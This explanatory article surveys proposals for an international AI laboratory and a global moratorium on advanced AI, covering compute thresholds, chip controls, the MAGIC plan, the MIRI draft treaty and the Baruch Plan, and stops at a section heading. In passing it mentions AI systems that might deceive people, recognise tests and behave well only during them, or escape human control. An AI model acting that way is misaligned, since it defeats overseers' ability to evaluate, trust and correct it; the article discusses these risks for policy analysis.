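# Proposals for an international AI research body and a global moratorium on advanced AI

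## What an international AI research body is, and the terms the debate uses

An international AI research body would be an organisation that governments create by treaty to take charge of part of the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers and campaigners have proposed versions of the idea since 2023. In some, the body builds the most powerful systems itself. In others, it does safety research, writes standards or inspects data centres. One rival proposal has no laboratory, only an agreed halt. Nearly all of them rest on the belief that AI companies and their home states are in a race in which nobody can safely slow down alone. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, he asked governments only "to begin discussions" on a common framework for managing the risks, according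 to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He grouped the measures this would involve by who must agree to them. A single company can admit outside evaluators on its own, as Anthropic has begun to do. Limiting the pace of progress also requires the agreement of competing companies and, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems, of their governments. The last group requires coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both released new models in the week after their first calls for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases are what we would expect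 if the race argument is right, though one or both companies may still have slowed.

States face the same problem. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, pointed out that the geopolitical rewards of AI may discourage governments from regulating it properly. Their second reason for acting internationally was that the harm crosses borders. A country with excellent rules is still exposed to an accident in a country with poor ones, or to a weapon that someone designs there with AI.

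A little game theory shows what a treaty would have to change. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. Write $R$ for what a state gets if both hold back, $P$ if both race, $T$ if it races while the other holds back, and $S$ if it holds back while the other races. Being the only one to hold back is worse than a race, so $S < P$. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability $p$ does better by holding back itself when

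$$p(R - T) > (1 - p)(P - S).$$

Whether a state should halt depends mostly on whether $T$ is bigger than $R$. If it would rather win the race than share a halt, the left side is negative and no amount of trust is enough. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty can escape it only by changing the payoffs, with penalties for racing or rewards for staying in. If a state prefers the shared halt, for instance because it expects the winner to lose control of what it builds, restraint is the better choice once $p$ exceeds $(P-S)/[(P-S)+(R-T)]$. For example, if the loss from being left behind is three times the gain from a shared halt over winning alone, each state needs to be more than 75% confident that the other will halt. Inspections help in this case because they raise $p$.

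Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, has this second situation in mind in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), which argues that restraint becomes rational when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that enforceable limits can provide that confidence where trust can't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) formally models the choice facing rival superpowers and finds that a moratorium, an agreed ban on developing AI beyond a stated limit, need not go against a state's self-interest, though there currently seems to be little room for one. The disagreement over whether a treaty is possible is therefore partly about whether the winner of the race would keep control of its AI. People who think it probably would see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think it would probably lose control see an assurance problem, which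 is easier to solve.

Not everyone accepts that there is a race of this kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company was not locked into one and had slowed down on its own before, ABC News reported. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same session that the race "is not a law of nature" but came from the companies' own choices. Bengio drew the opposite lesson from Altman, though. Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he urged governments to adopt binding international rules and not to leave the matter to the companies.

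ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* raises a more awkward objection for supporters of a treaty. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and borrow methods that American laboratories have already proved. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so on these estimates the United States could regulate a good deal without any agreement with China. This argument works for a slowdown that uses up only part of the American lead, but not for an open-ended halt, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up even if they progressed slowly. The case for a treaty therefore gets stronger the more restraint someone wants.

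Support for coordination does not imply support for a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable.

### How a treaty creates an organisation

Governments negotiate a treaty's text, and their representatives sign it. A state that has signed is called a signatory. In most cases it becomes a party only when it ratifies the treaty, which means formally accepting that it is bound, usually after its parliament has agreed. The treaty does not bind non-parties, which is why so much of the debate concerns which states would stay out. It normally takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it.

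If the text sets up an intergovernmental organisation, that organisation has its own legal personality, so it can hire staff, own buildings and sign contracts. Its budget typically comes from members' contributions, and its organs are often an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a permanent staff. Some organisations give each member one vote, while others use weighted voting, in which votes are allotted according to something like investment or use.

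Two existing agreements show parts of this process. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a system may be. North Macedonia signed it in May 2026. Ratification still required a legal review and changes to national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

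In the other agreement, signed on July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, agreed to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. This is the closest thing yet to an international AI body. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists its aims as cooperation and global governance. These aims do not include a laboratory or a limit on what anyone may build.

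### Weights, compute and chips

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent. This is a serious problem for an international laboratory, because any member with access to the weights could leak them.

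The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A run with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens thus takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the largest runs take more. One chip sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 475 years to complete the example run, so finishing it in a month would take about 5,800 such chips.

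This is why most proposals try to control chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms can pass from hand to hand at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and the authors credit them with four useful properties:

- Thousands of them in one place draw a great deal of electricity, so large sites are detectable.
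- A supplier or government can deny them to a particular user.
- Their computing power is easy to measure and report.
- A few companies dominate key steps of their production.

A treaty can set a compute threshold, a number of training FLOP above which a developer must report a training run, seek approval for it, or not start it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is based on such thresholds and on chip tracking.

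The method has known weak points. Sastry and colleagues warn that small specialised models can be dangerous without much compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. The larger worry is that progress makes training cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost 100 million dollars to train would cost one million four years later. The estimates date from 2022 and 2023 and rest partly on image recognition, so the exact rate is doubtful. But costs are clearly falling, and a threshold that nobody can lower will gradually stop covering the systems it was meant for.

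### Frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Because that level changes as the technology improves, a treaty that restricts "frontier models" without a numerical threshold restricts something different each year. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at essentially all economically useful mental work, though proposals define it in different ways. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than people at all mental tasks. Definitions of this term also vary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* requires only that a system greatly exceed people in virtually all economically relevant fields. Such differences would matter in a treaty because they determine when a ban starts to restrict development.

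Since September 2026, the term "super intelligence" has also been confusing because it can now mean AI in general. President Trump issued an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" across US federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Some news outlets have adopted the new name. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for the AI that armies already have, then quotes a member of Congress who wants to ban artificial superintelligence. Treaty proposals use the word in the older, narrower sense.

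### Four functions that proposals mix

Some people want "a CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Others want "an IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. These are different proposals, and separating four functions helps to distinguish them.

The body could do research, either building frontier models or only studying how to make them safe. It could set standards that governments then write into their own laws. It could also check compliance, and Ho and colleagues describe a range of ways to do this, from states reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, through reviews of whether each government regulates properly, as in civil aviation, to inspections of large data centres, modelled partly on IAEA checks on nuclear material. It could also forbid AI development outside its own facilities or above a stated limit.

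Any of these can exist without research. CERN does research without forbidding anyone else to build an accelerator. A ban, however, relies on inspection, because without it countries would still have to trust each other to comply, which is the problem the treaty was supposed to solve.

Ho and colleagues, eleven authors who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, drew the best-known early map of this ground in July 2023. They listed eight functions in two groups. Under science and technology came safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI and spreading access to it. Under rules and enforcement came setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. From these they put together four model institutions, which line up with the four functions like this:

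| Model institution | Does research | Sets standards | Inspects | Forbids outside development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | No, it assesses existing science | No | No | No |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | No | Yes | Possibly | No, though it might control inputs |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Possibly builds frontier AI, or buys access to it | No | No | No |
| AI Safety Project | Yes, on safety | No | No | No |

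The Commission would resemble the UN's climate panel, whose assessment drew on 234 scientists and 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was much thinner in 2023, which would leave more room for politics to influence the Commission's findings. The Governance Organization would have trouble getting states to join and writing standards as fast as the technology changes. States may fear that others will cheat secretly or that inspectors will take their secrets. The paper suggests inducements such as giving members access to AI or chips, and restricting imports of AI from countries without certification.

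The Collaborative's purpose is to spread powerful technology, but the most powerful systems may be the least safe to spread. The Safety Project, partly modeled on CERN, would need deep access to AI models that companies guard closely, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where the risky work happens. Ho and colleagues do not recommend any of the four outright.

Later proposals changed what the last column of the table lists. None of the eight functions prohibits building advanced AI elsewhere. Control of inputs comes closest, and the paper presents it as a possibility for the longer term. The paper also predicts that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult. The more radical designs are based on the view that governments must attempt this monitoring anyway.

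### The five designs and the opposing view

- One international laboratory with a monopoly, as in the 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), builds advanced AI and bans everyone else from doing so.
- A moratorium treaty, such as that of Scher and colleagues, builds nothing and bans development beyond a stated limit for everyone it binds.
- A US-led coalition builds AGI jointly and restricts rival projects inside its member countries.
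- A shared research institute does AI research, and may build models, but bans nobody else from building them.
- An inspection or standards agency builds nothing and sets conditions for other developers without a general ban.
- Opponents of a central body want no international organisation either to build AI or to ban it, and would leave both decisions to national governments and companies.

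## One international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the best-known plan for a laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. The consortium would be exclusive, meaning that nobody else could train AI above a set limit. It would focus on safety, so its researchers would look for designs that people can understand and keep within bounds before making anything more powerful. It would be among the most secure sites on Earth. It would also be collective, with a treaty to create it and all member states sharing the benefits.

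### Why testing a finished model may be too late

Hausenloy and colleagues object to the usual practice of testing a model only after a company has trained it, because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. Governments can regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to build one, and Hausenloy and colleagues want the same for AI. They also note that developers discover some abilities only after millions of people have used a model. Better tests may not solve these problems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a British government institute that evaluates AI models as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

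This is a good argument for controlling training runs before they start, but it doesn't show that there should be only one laboratory. A regulator could require approval for each run and give inspectors at every company the power to stop it. A monopoly would also remove competition. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to be less capable for the same amount of computing power, which they call a "safety tax". A company that accepts this loss of capability loses customers to one that doesn't, while a laboratory without rivals can accept it for as long as necessary. So the case for a monopoly depends mainly on the race between developers, and someone who doubts there is a race has little reason to go beyond licensing.

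### How the ban would work

The MAGIC proposal includes two limits, both measured in training FLOP. National governments would closely monitor and regularly audit training runs above the lower limit, the "Frontier Threshold", and require reports on them. They would forbid any run outside MAGIC above the higher limit, the "Horizon Threshold", for which the proposal suggests $10^{24}$ FLOP. About 965 chips, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, could finish a run of that size in 30 days. The limit was strict even in 2023, since GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, according to outside estimates.

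Member states would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to block training runs above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring because these companies already track the size of training runs. That seems optimistic, since Google and Meta train models in their own data centres and would have to enforce the limit on themselves, even when they wanted to exceed it. A customer could also divide a run among several providers. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that governments could require data centres to disclose large runs to international auditors, which would help with the first problem.

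In the longer term, members would also control advanced AI chips. They would keep a directory of the chips and refuse to export them, their designs or the equipment for making them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. This looked manageable when the paper was written. The paper cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

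The harder problem is that the limit has to keep falling. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a 2026 proposal that builds on MAGIC, puts improvements in training efficiency at about threefold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, then to keep banning the same systems MAGIC would have to lower its limit after $t$ years to

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{24}}{g^t}.$$

With $g = 3$, the limit would be about $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP after three years. After ten years it would be $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which a single chip of the kind described above could perform in about 12 hours. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the ban would end much of the research that makes training more efficient. But even if $g$ fell to 1.5, after ten years 17 such chips could complete a forbidden run in a month.

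Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a limit based on compute may eventually stop working. They propose lowering it over time and investing in safety research meanwhile. Their laboratory would then have to find a safe way to build advanced AI before the ban became unenforceable. This is also one of the better reasons for having a laboratory, because a halt that gets harder to enforce every year is more useful if someone works on safety while it lasts.

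### What the laboratory would build

MAGIC's researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to make them easier to interpret and their capabilities easier to predict. Their first goal would be a provably safe system as capable as existing ones. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

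Hausenloy and colleagues mention two approaches to designing safer AI. "Cognitive emulation" tries to make a system's limits predictable by imitating human thought. It was a research programme of Conjecture, the company where Miotti worked. The "open agency" approach separates an AI's model of the world from the parts that plan and act. The authors admit that there is little evidence yet that these safer designs work, and that they could not compete with ordinary models given more compute.

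Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, gave examples of the evidence a developer might present for its system's safety, such as a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own, but conceded that experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. Unless this changed, MAGIC would amount to a moratorium and a research institute for its first years, and perhaps decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement. It calls for a long moratorium and suggests that an international project might slowly and cautiously develop advanced AI while the halt lasts.

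The laboratory would have products to share before it reached that point. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be narrow scientific tools that extend what AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has done for biology. Copying a discovery costs almost nothing, so the laboratory could give it to every member. If it later built general systems that were safe enough, members could use them across their economies and divide the profits.

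### Secrecy inside the laboratory

Under the proposal, MAGIC would keep its machines off the internet and divide its scientists' work so that few people know everything. Staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would sign secrecy agreements enforceable by imprisonment and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country. The proposal suggests Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China.

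The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a big project can keep its secrets. This is a poor example, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union detailed designs from Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American one. The project hid its work from the public much better than from the Soviet Union, the rival that most wanted it. MAGIC would also have to admit scientists from rival governments.

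A rough calculation shows why the authors want few people inside. Suppose each person with access has a chance $q$ of leaking the main secrets in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak from $n$ people over $T$ years is

$$1 - (1-q)^{nT}.$$

If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret in any year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is about 63% when 1,000 people know it and about 10% when 100 do. Compartments help because they reduce the number of people who know each secret. The calculation leaves out theft by hacking, which may be the greater danger.

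Secrecy would extend to the research findings. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. For example, MAGIC might discover how to get the same performance from a smaller model, which would be easier to understand, but anyone who learned the method could use it to make the largest existing models much more capable.

Secrecy could make the laboratory worse at its main job. Outside scientists find mistakes in safety research by trying to reproduce and criticise it, which they couldn't do with results they weren't allowed to see. Member governments would have to take the laboratory's word that its systems were safe, or rely on the few of their nationals who worked there. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that many research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress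 on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, as a possible compromise. They would also let outsiders do some safety research, such as working out how models reach their answers.

One discovery can make AI both safer and more capable, as the example of the smaller model shows. A rule to publish findings that improve safety without increasing capability might be sensible, but it would often fail to settle what to publish.

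### Who would belong

The treaty would be open to all countries. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing it with an initial group of supporters, who would promise early on to let others join. Joining would give countries a share of the benefits and some influence over AI, which many would otherwise lack. Wider membership would benefit everyone because more countries would enforce the ban.

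Access to the most advanced research would be much narrower. The laboratory would choose scientists for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to represent many countries. The authors believe governments would join even without access to the research because of the economic benefits and greater safety. That is plausible for countries with no hope of building advanced AI themselves, but less so for China or the United States, which would be giving up their own programmes and would want to know exactly what the laboratory was doing.

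The authors do not say how the treaty's members would vote, how much each would pay, or who would decide that a system was safe enough to expand. They deliberately set aside whether the plan is politically feasible and what laws would enforce the ban. They only sketch a route to the treaty, in which the United States and a few other countries would first impose moratoria at home and then build the treaty on them.

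### How the idea changed

*Taking control*, written for the AI safety summit that Britain held in November 2023, makes MAGIC a regulator as well as a laboratory. MAGIC would set and revise the compute limits and maintain a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, alerting officials and quickly stopping training runs or withdrawing models. Regulators would practise using it, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The paper also proposes stricter rules for systems not covered by the ban. The first paper had asked mainly for monitoring, reports and audits, but companies whose systems exceeded a "danger threshold" would now have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that those systems were safe.

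Combining these jobs creates a conflict of interest. MAGIC would decide how much AI development everyone else could do and help decide whether its own work was safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974. An independent inspectorate with authority over the laboratory would be an obvious remedy.

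*Taking control* set an extremely ambitious timetable, with most of the major AI powers signing a treaty within 12 months of the summit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) supplied a draft treaty but left the creation of an international enforcement agency to later negotiations. No government adopted the draft.

Other proposals set different limits. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would let a joint laboratory work above $10^{23}$ FLOP but forbid anyone, including that laboratory, from exceeding $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, bases its limits on levels of risk instead of FLOP.

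| Proposal | Only the laboratory may develop | Nobody may develop |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC and *Taking control* | Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | No fixed limit, but the laboratory stops if it cannot prove safety |
| Bilge's draft treaty | Above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| *Framework Convention* | Very high-risk AI | Extreme-risk AI, until adequate safety measures exist |

Setting a ceiling for the laboratory itself improves on MAGIC. It partly answers critics who think the laboratory would be as dangerous as those it replaced, and governments could check a numerical limit more easily than judge a proof of safety.

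*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, puts the halt first. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep the arrangement from collapsing under rivalry between states. Humanity turns to the scientific foundations for powerful AI under human control only in Phase 2. The plan still includes a joint laboratory, called GUARD. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of how the plan would work in China, describes GUARD as a global alignment project in Phase 1.

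Besides limiting compute, *A Narrow Path* would forbid certain kinds of system, including AIs that substantially improve other AIs and AIs that can escape human control. These rules could cover dangerous systems that need little compute, but they are harder to write than compute limits. For example, the ban on AIs improving AIs is meant to be narrow because it applies only to systems "found" through mathematical optimisation. A reader of the online summary replied that this describes nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, because training is a form of optimisation.

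By June 2026, Miotti had narrowed his proposal. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an international prohibition, backed by monitoring, sanctions and export controls, but does not propose a laboratory. He argues that there is no technical way in sight to keep control over much smarter AIs. On that view, a laboratory has little to offer soon. His proposal is now close to the moratorium treaty of Scher and colleagues.

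### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy for controlling atomic energy. Its board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. The State Department published their proposal in 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

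*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium or control them through leases. The authority would also build and run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on explosives. Countries could do other research and operate safer reactors, but only under licences and inspection.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed international ownership of uranium mines because it judged inspection alone to be inadequate. If countries could legally mine uranium, inspectors would have to work out what each mine was for. If only the international authority could do so, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner's intentions. This is a strong argument for MAGIC over a licensing system, since any large training run outside the laboratory would be illegal without anyone having to judge whether it was dangerous.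 The argument does not favor MAGIC over a complete halt, because a halt is at least as simple to check.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, took a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He added definite punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages, and would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

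Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the Americans were still armed. The Americans would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan with no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

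At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The campaign page *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* calls the plan the most appropriate inspiration for an international AI laboratory and says it nearly achieved its goals. Despite the vote, the plan was not that close to success, because it could not work without the Soviet Union, which never accepted it and tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

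The order of steps probably contributed more to the failure than the veto did. Punishing a great power would have meant a major war under any voting rule, and Acheson thought Moscow would see Baruch's penalties as a threat of war. The order of steps mattered because neither government wanted to be without the bomb. Stalin had made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945. According to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Byrnes was among those who thought it foolish for the United States to give up such an advantage.

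### Which of these problems would return

The order of steps would be a problem for AI too, though in a different form. Hausenloy and colleagues want the United States and a few partners to stop first, which removes the main Soviet complaint of 1946 but would ask a lot of the leading country. The American lead over China is much shorter than Washington believed its nuclear lead to be, so the United States has less to give up, but a rival's secret programme would also become dangerous sooner.

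MAGIC's ban applies to training runs, but companies have already trained many models above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Unless the treaty also required them to hand over or delete these models, the countries ahead today would keep their advantage and others could not catch up. The American stockpile posed a similar problem under Baruch's plan. However, a government could count bombs as it dismantled them, whereas nobody can be sure of having found every copy of a model's weights.

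Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants also recognised that an international authority could not operate without American knowledge, but that sharing it could speed up a rival's bomb. MAGIC would have less protection against this risk, because a country that took its methods might then need fewer chips, whereas a country that learned how to build a bomb still needed uranium and huge plants.

The consultants also relied on a technical line between safe and dangerous activities. That line depended partly on "denaturing", which means mixing other material into nuclear fuel to make it harder to use in a bomb. After the report came out, a group of scientists issued a statement, reproduced in the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, to clarify how much safety denaturing gave, because they said the public had misunderstood it. A compute threshold could mislead people in the same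 way, especially as it becomes outdated.

Transferring AI laboratories to an international authority would be harder than transferring the US bomb programme would have been in 1946. The US government owned that programme, so it could have handed over the plants with an act of Congress. Private companies own the leading AI laboratories, and their investors would demand compensation or go to court. Controlling the supply of advanced chips should be easier than controlling uranium, because only a handful of suppliers provide the chips, while many countries have uranium deposits.

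The most hopeful difference from nuclear weapons is that governments might not expect to control what they were giving up. Truman and Stalin had good reason to think that they could control a bomb, so they faced a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that expected to lose control of superintelligence would face only an assurance problem, which is easier to solve. Miotti relies on this when he argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. For MAGIC, however, this reason to cooperate would weaken as the laboratory succeeded. A system that its researchers had proved controllable would be extremely valuable to whichever government seized it, so members would again have to worry about who controlled it.

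The consultants of 1946 wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. A single laboratory in Singapore would lack that protection. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* instead proposes concentrating most of the world's advanced computing power in several secure facilities and giving member states the means to shut down dangerous work there. This would make it harder for one government, or the laboratory's own managers, to take over. But any member with that power could also stop the project for bad reasons, so the states would need to agree on when they were allowed to use it.

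## A treaty that stops advanced AI development and builds nothing

Supporters of a moratorium object to an international laboratory building superintelligence as much as to OpenAI building it. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares such a laboratory to a group of alchemists. Working together would not help them turn lead into gold, because none of them knows how. Likewise, if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference whether a company, an army or an international body owns it.

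Exempting the laboratory also makes the limit harder to defend. If a training run is safe enough for the laboratory, governments will ask why they can't do the same for their own urgent projects. If it isn't safe, the laboratory shouldn't do it either. This argument only works if extra care does little to reduce the risk. With smallpox, care matters enough that governments allow two laboratories in the world to keep the live virus, because those two have the security and expertise to handle it. Supporters of a moratorium can answer that nobody knows how to contain a superintelligence the way virologists contain smallpox.

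The main argument for an exempt laboratory is that safety researchers need capable models to study. For example, a model might have to be very capable before it can recognise tests and behave well only during them. Miotti accepted this point in a 2023 draft treaty, under which the enforcement agency would also have studied highly powerful AI to learn how to control it.

Scher and colleagues likewise expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in very advanced systems, but they think humanity could not recover from a mistake made with such systems. The value of a laboratory therefore depends on whether some systems are advanced enough to show the new problems but too weak to do irreparable harm. Studying such systems could be extremely useful, but nobody knows how to tell when a system has become too powerful to study safely.

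Safety researchers would still have plenty to work on during a halt. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them. Their draft also allows exceptions for safety evaluations, which could include training runs above the limit. So even without creating an exempt laboratory, the treaty could permit some of the work one would do, though the United States or China could veto any exception.

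### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their November 2025 draft gives most of the power to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could admit other countries. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would run the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other parties could advise the council but not vote on it.

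The rules for training depend on its size:

- Nobody may start a new training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, the same limit as in the MAGIC proposal.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and give the technical body access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
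- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train an existing model further.

The last rule exists because the weights of many powerful models are already public. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they can try to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, to keep their chips at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At half their top speed, they perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. But ten such clusters working together could complete a forbidden run in about ten weeks, so the draft bans linking small clusters to get around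 the limit. Owners could still use chips at monitored sites to run existing services such as ChatGPT.

Parties would also have to restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better methods would otherwise gradually make the compute limit ineffective. They would also restrict research on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across scattered sites. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and a ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing the research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

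They would still allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities. It would often be hard to know beforehand whether it will. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about seven. A regulator in 2017 could easily have approved the translation work as a harmless application.

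The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent, just as with uranium mines under the Acheson-Lilienthal report. But a company could break the treaty with a model that nobody thinks is dangerous.

### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to the agreement, which they call hypothetical. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test the inspection methods. Once the full agreement took effect, countries would work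 on making superintelligence safe, and build it only after they had succeeded.

Governments are not ready to accept large steps, so it makes sense to start with small ones. But the agreement would become less effective while they prepared. Scher and colleagues warn that delay spreads AI chips more widely and makes secret data centres more likely. Better training methods would also weaken the compute limit in the meantime.

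A further problem is that the draft permits people to run existing models. In August 2025, the draft's assessment was that these did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. That looks doubtful now. AI writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, up from a few percent in early 2025, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026). If existing models can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would need to know what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

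### How the 2023 treaty differs

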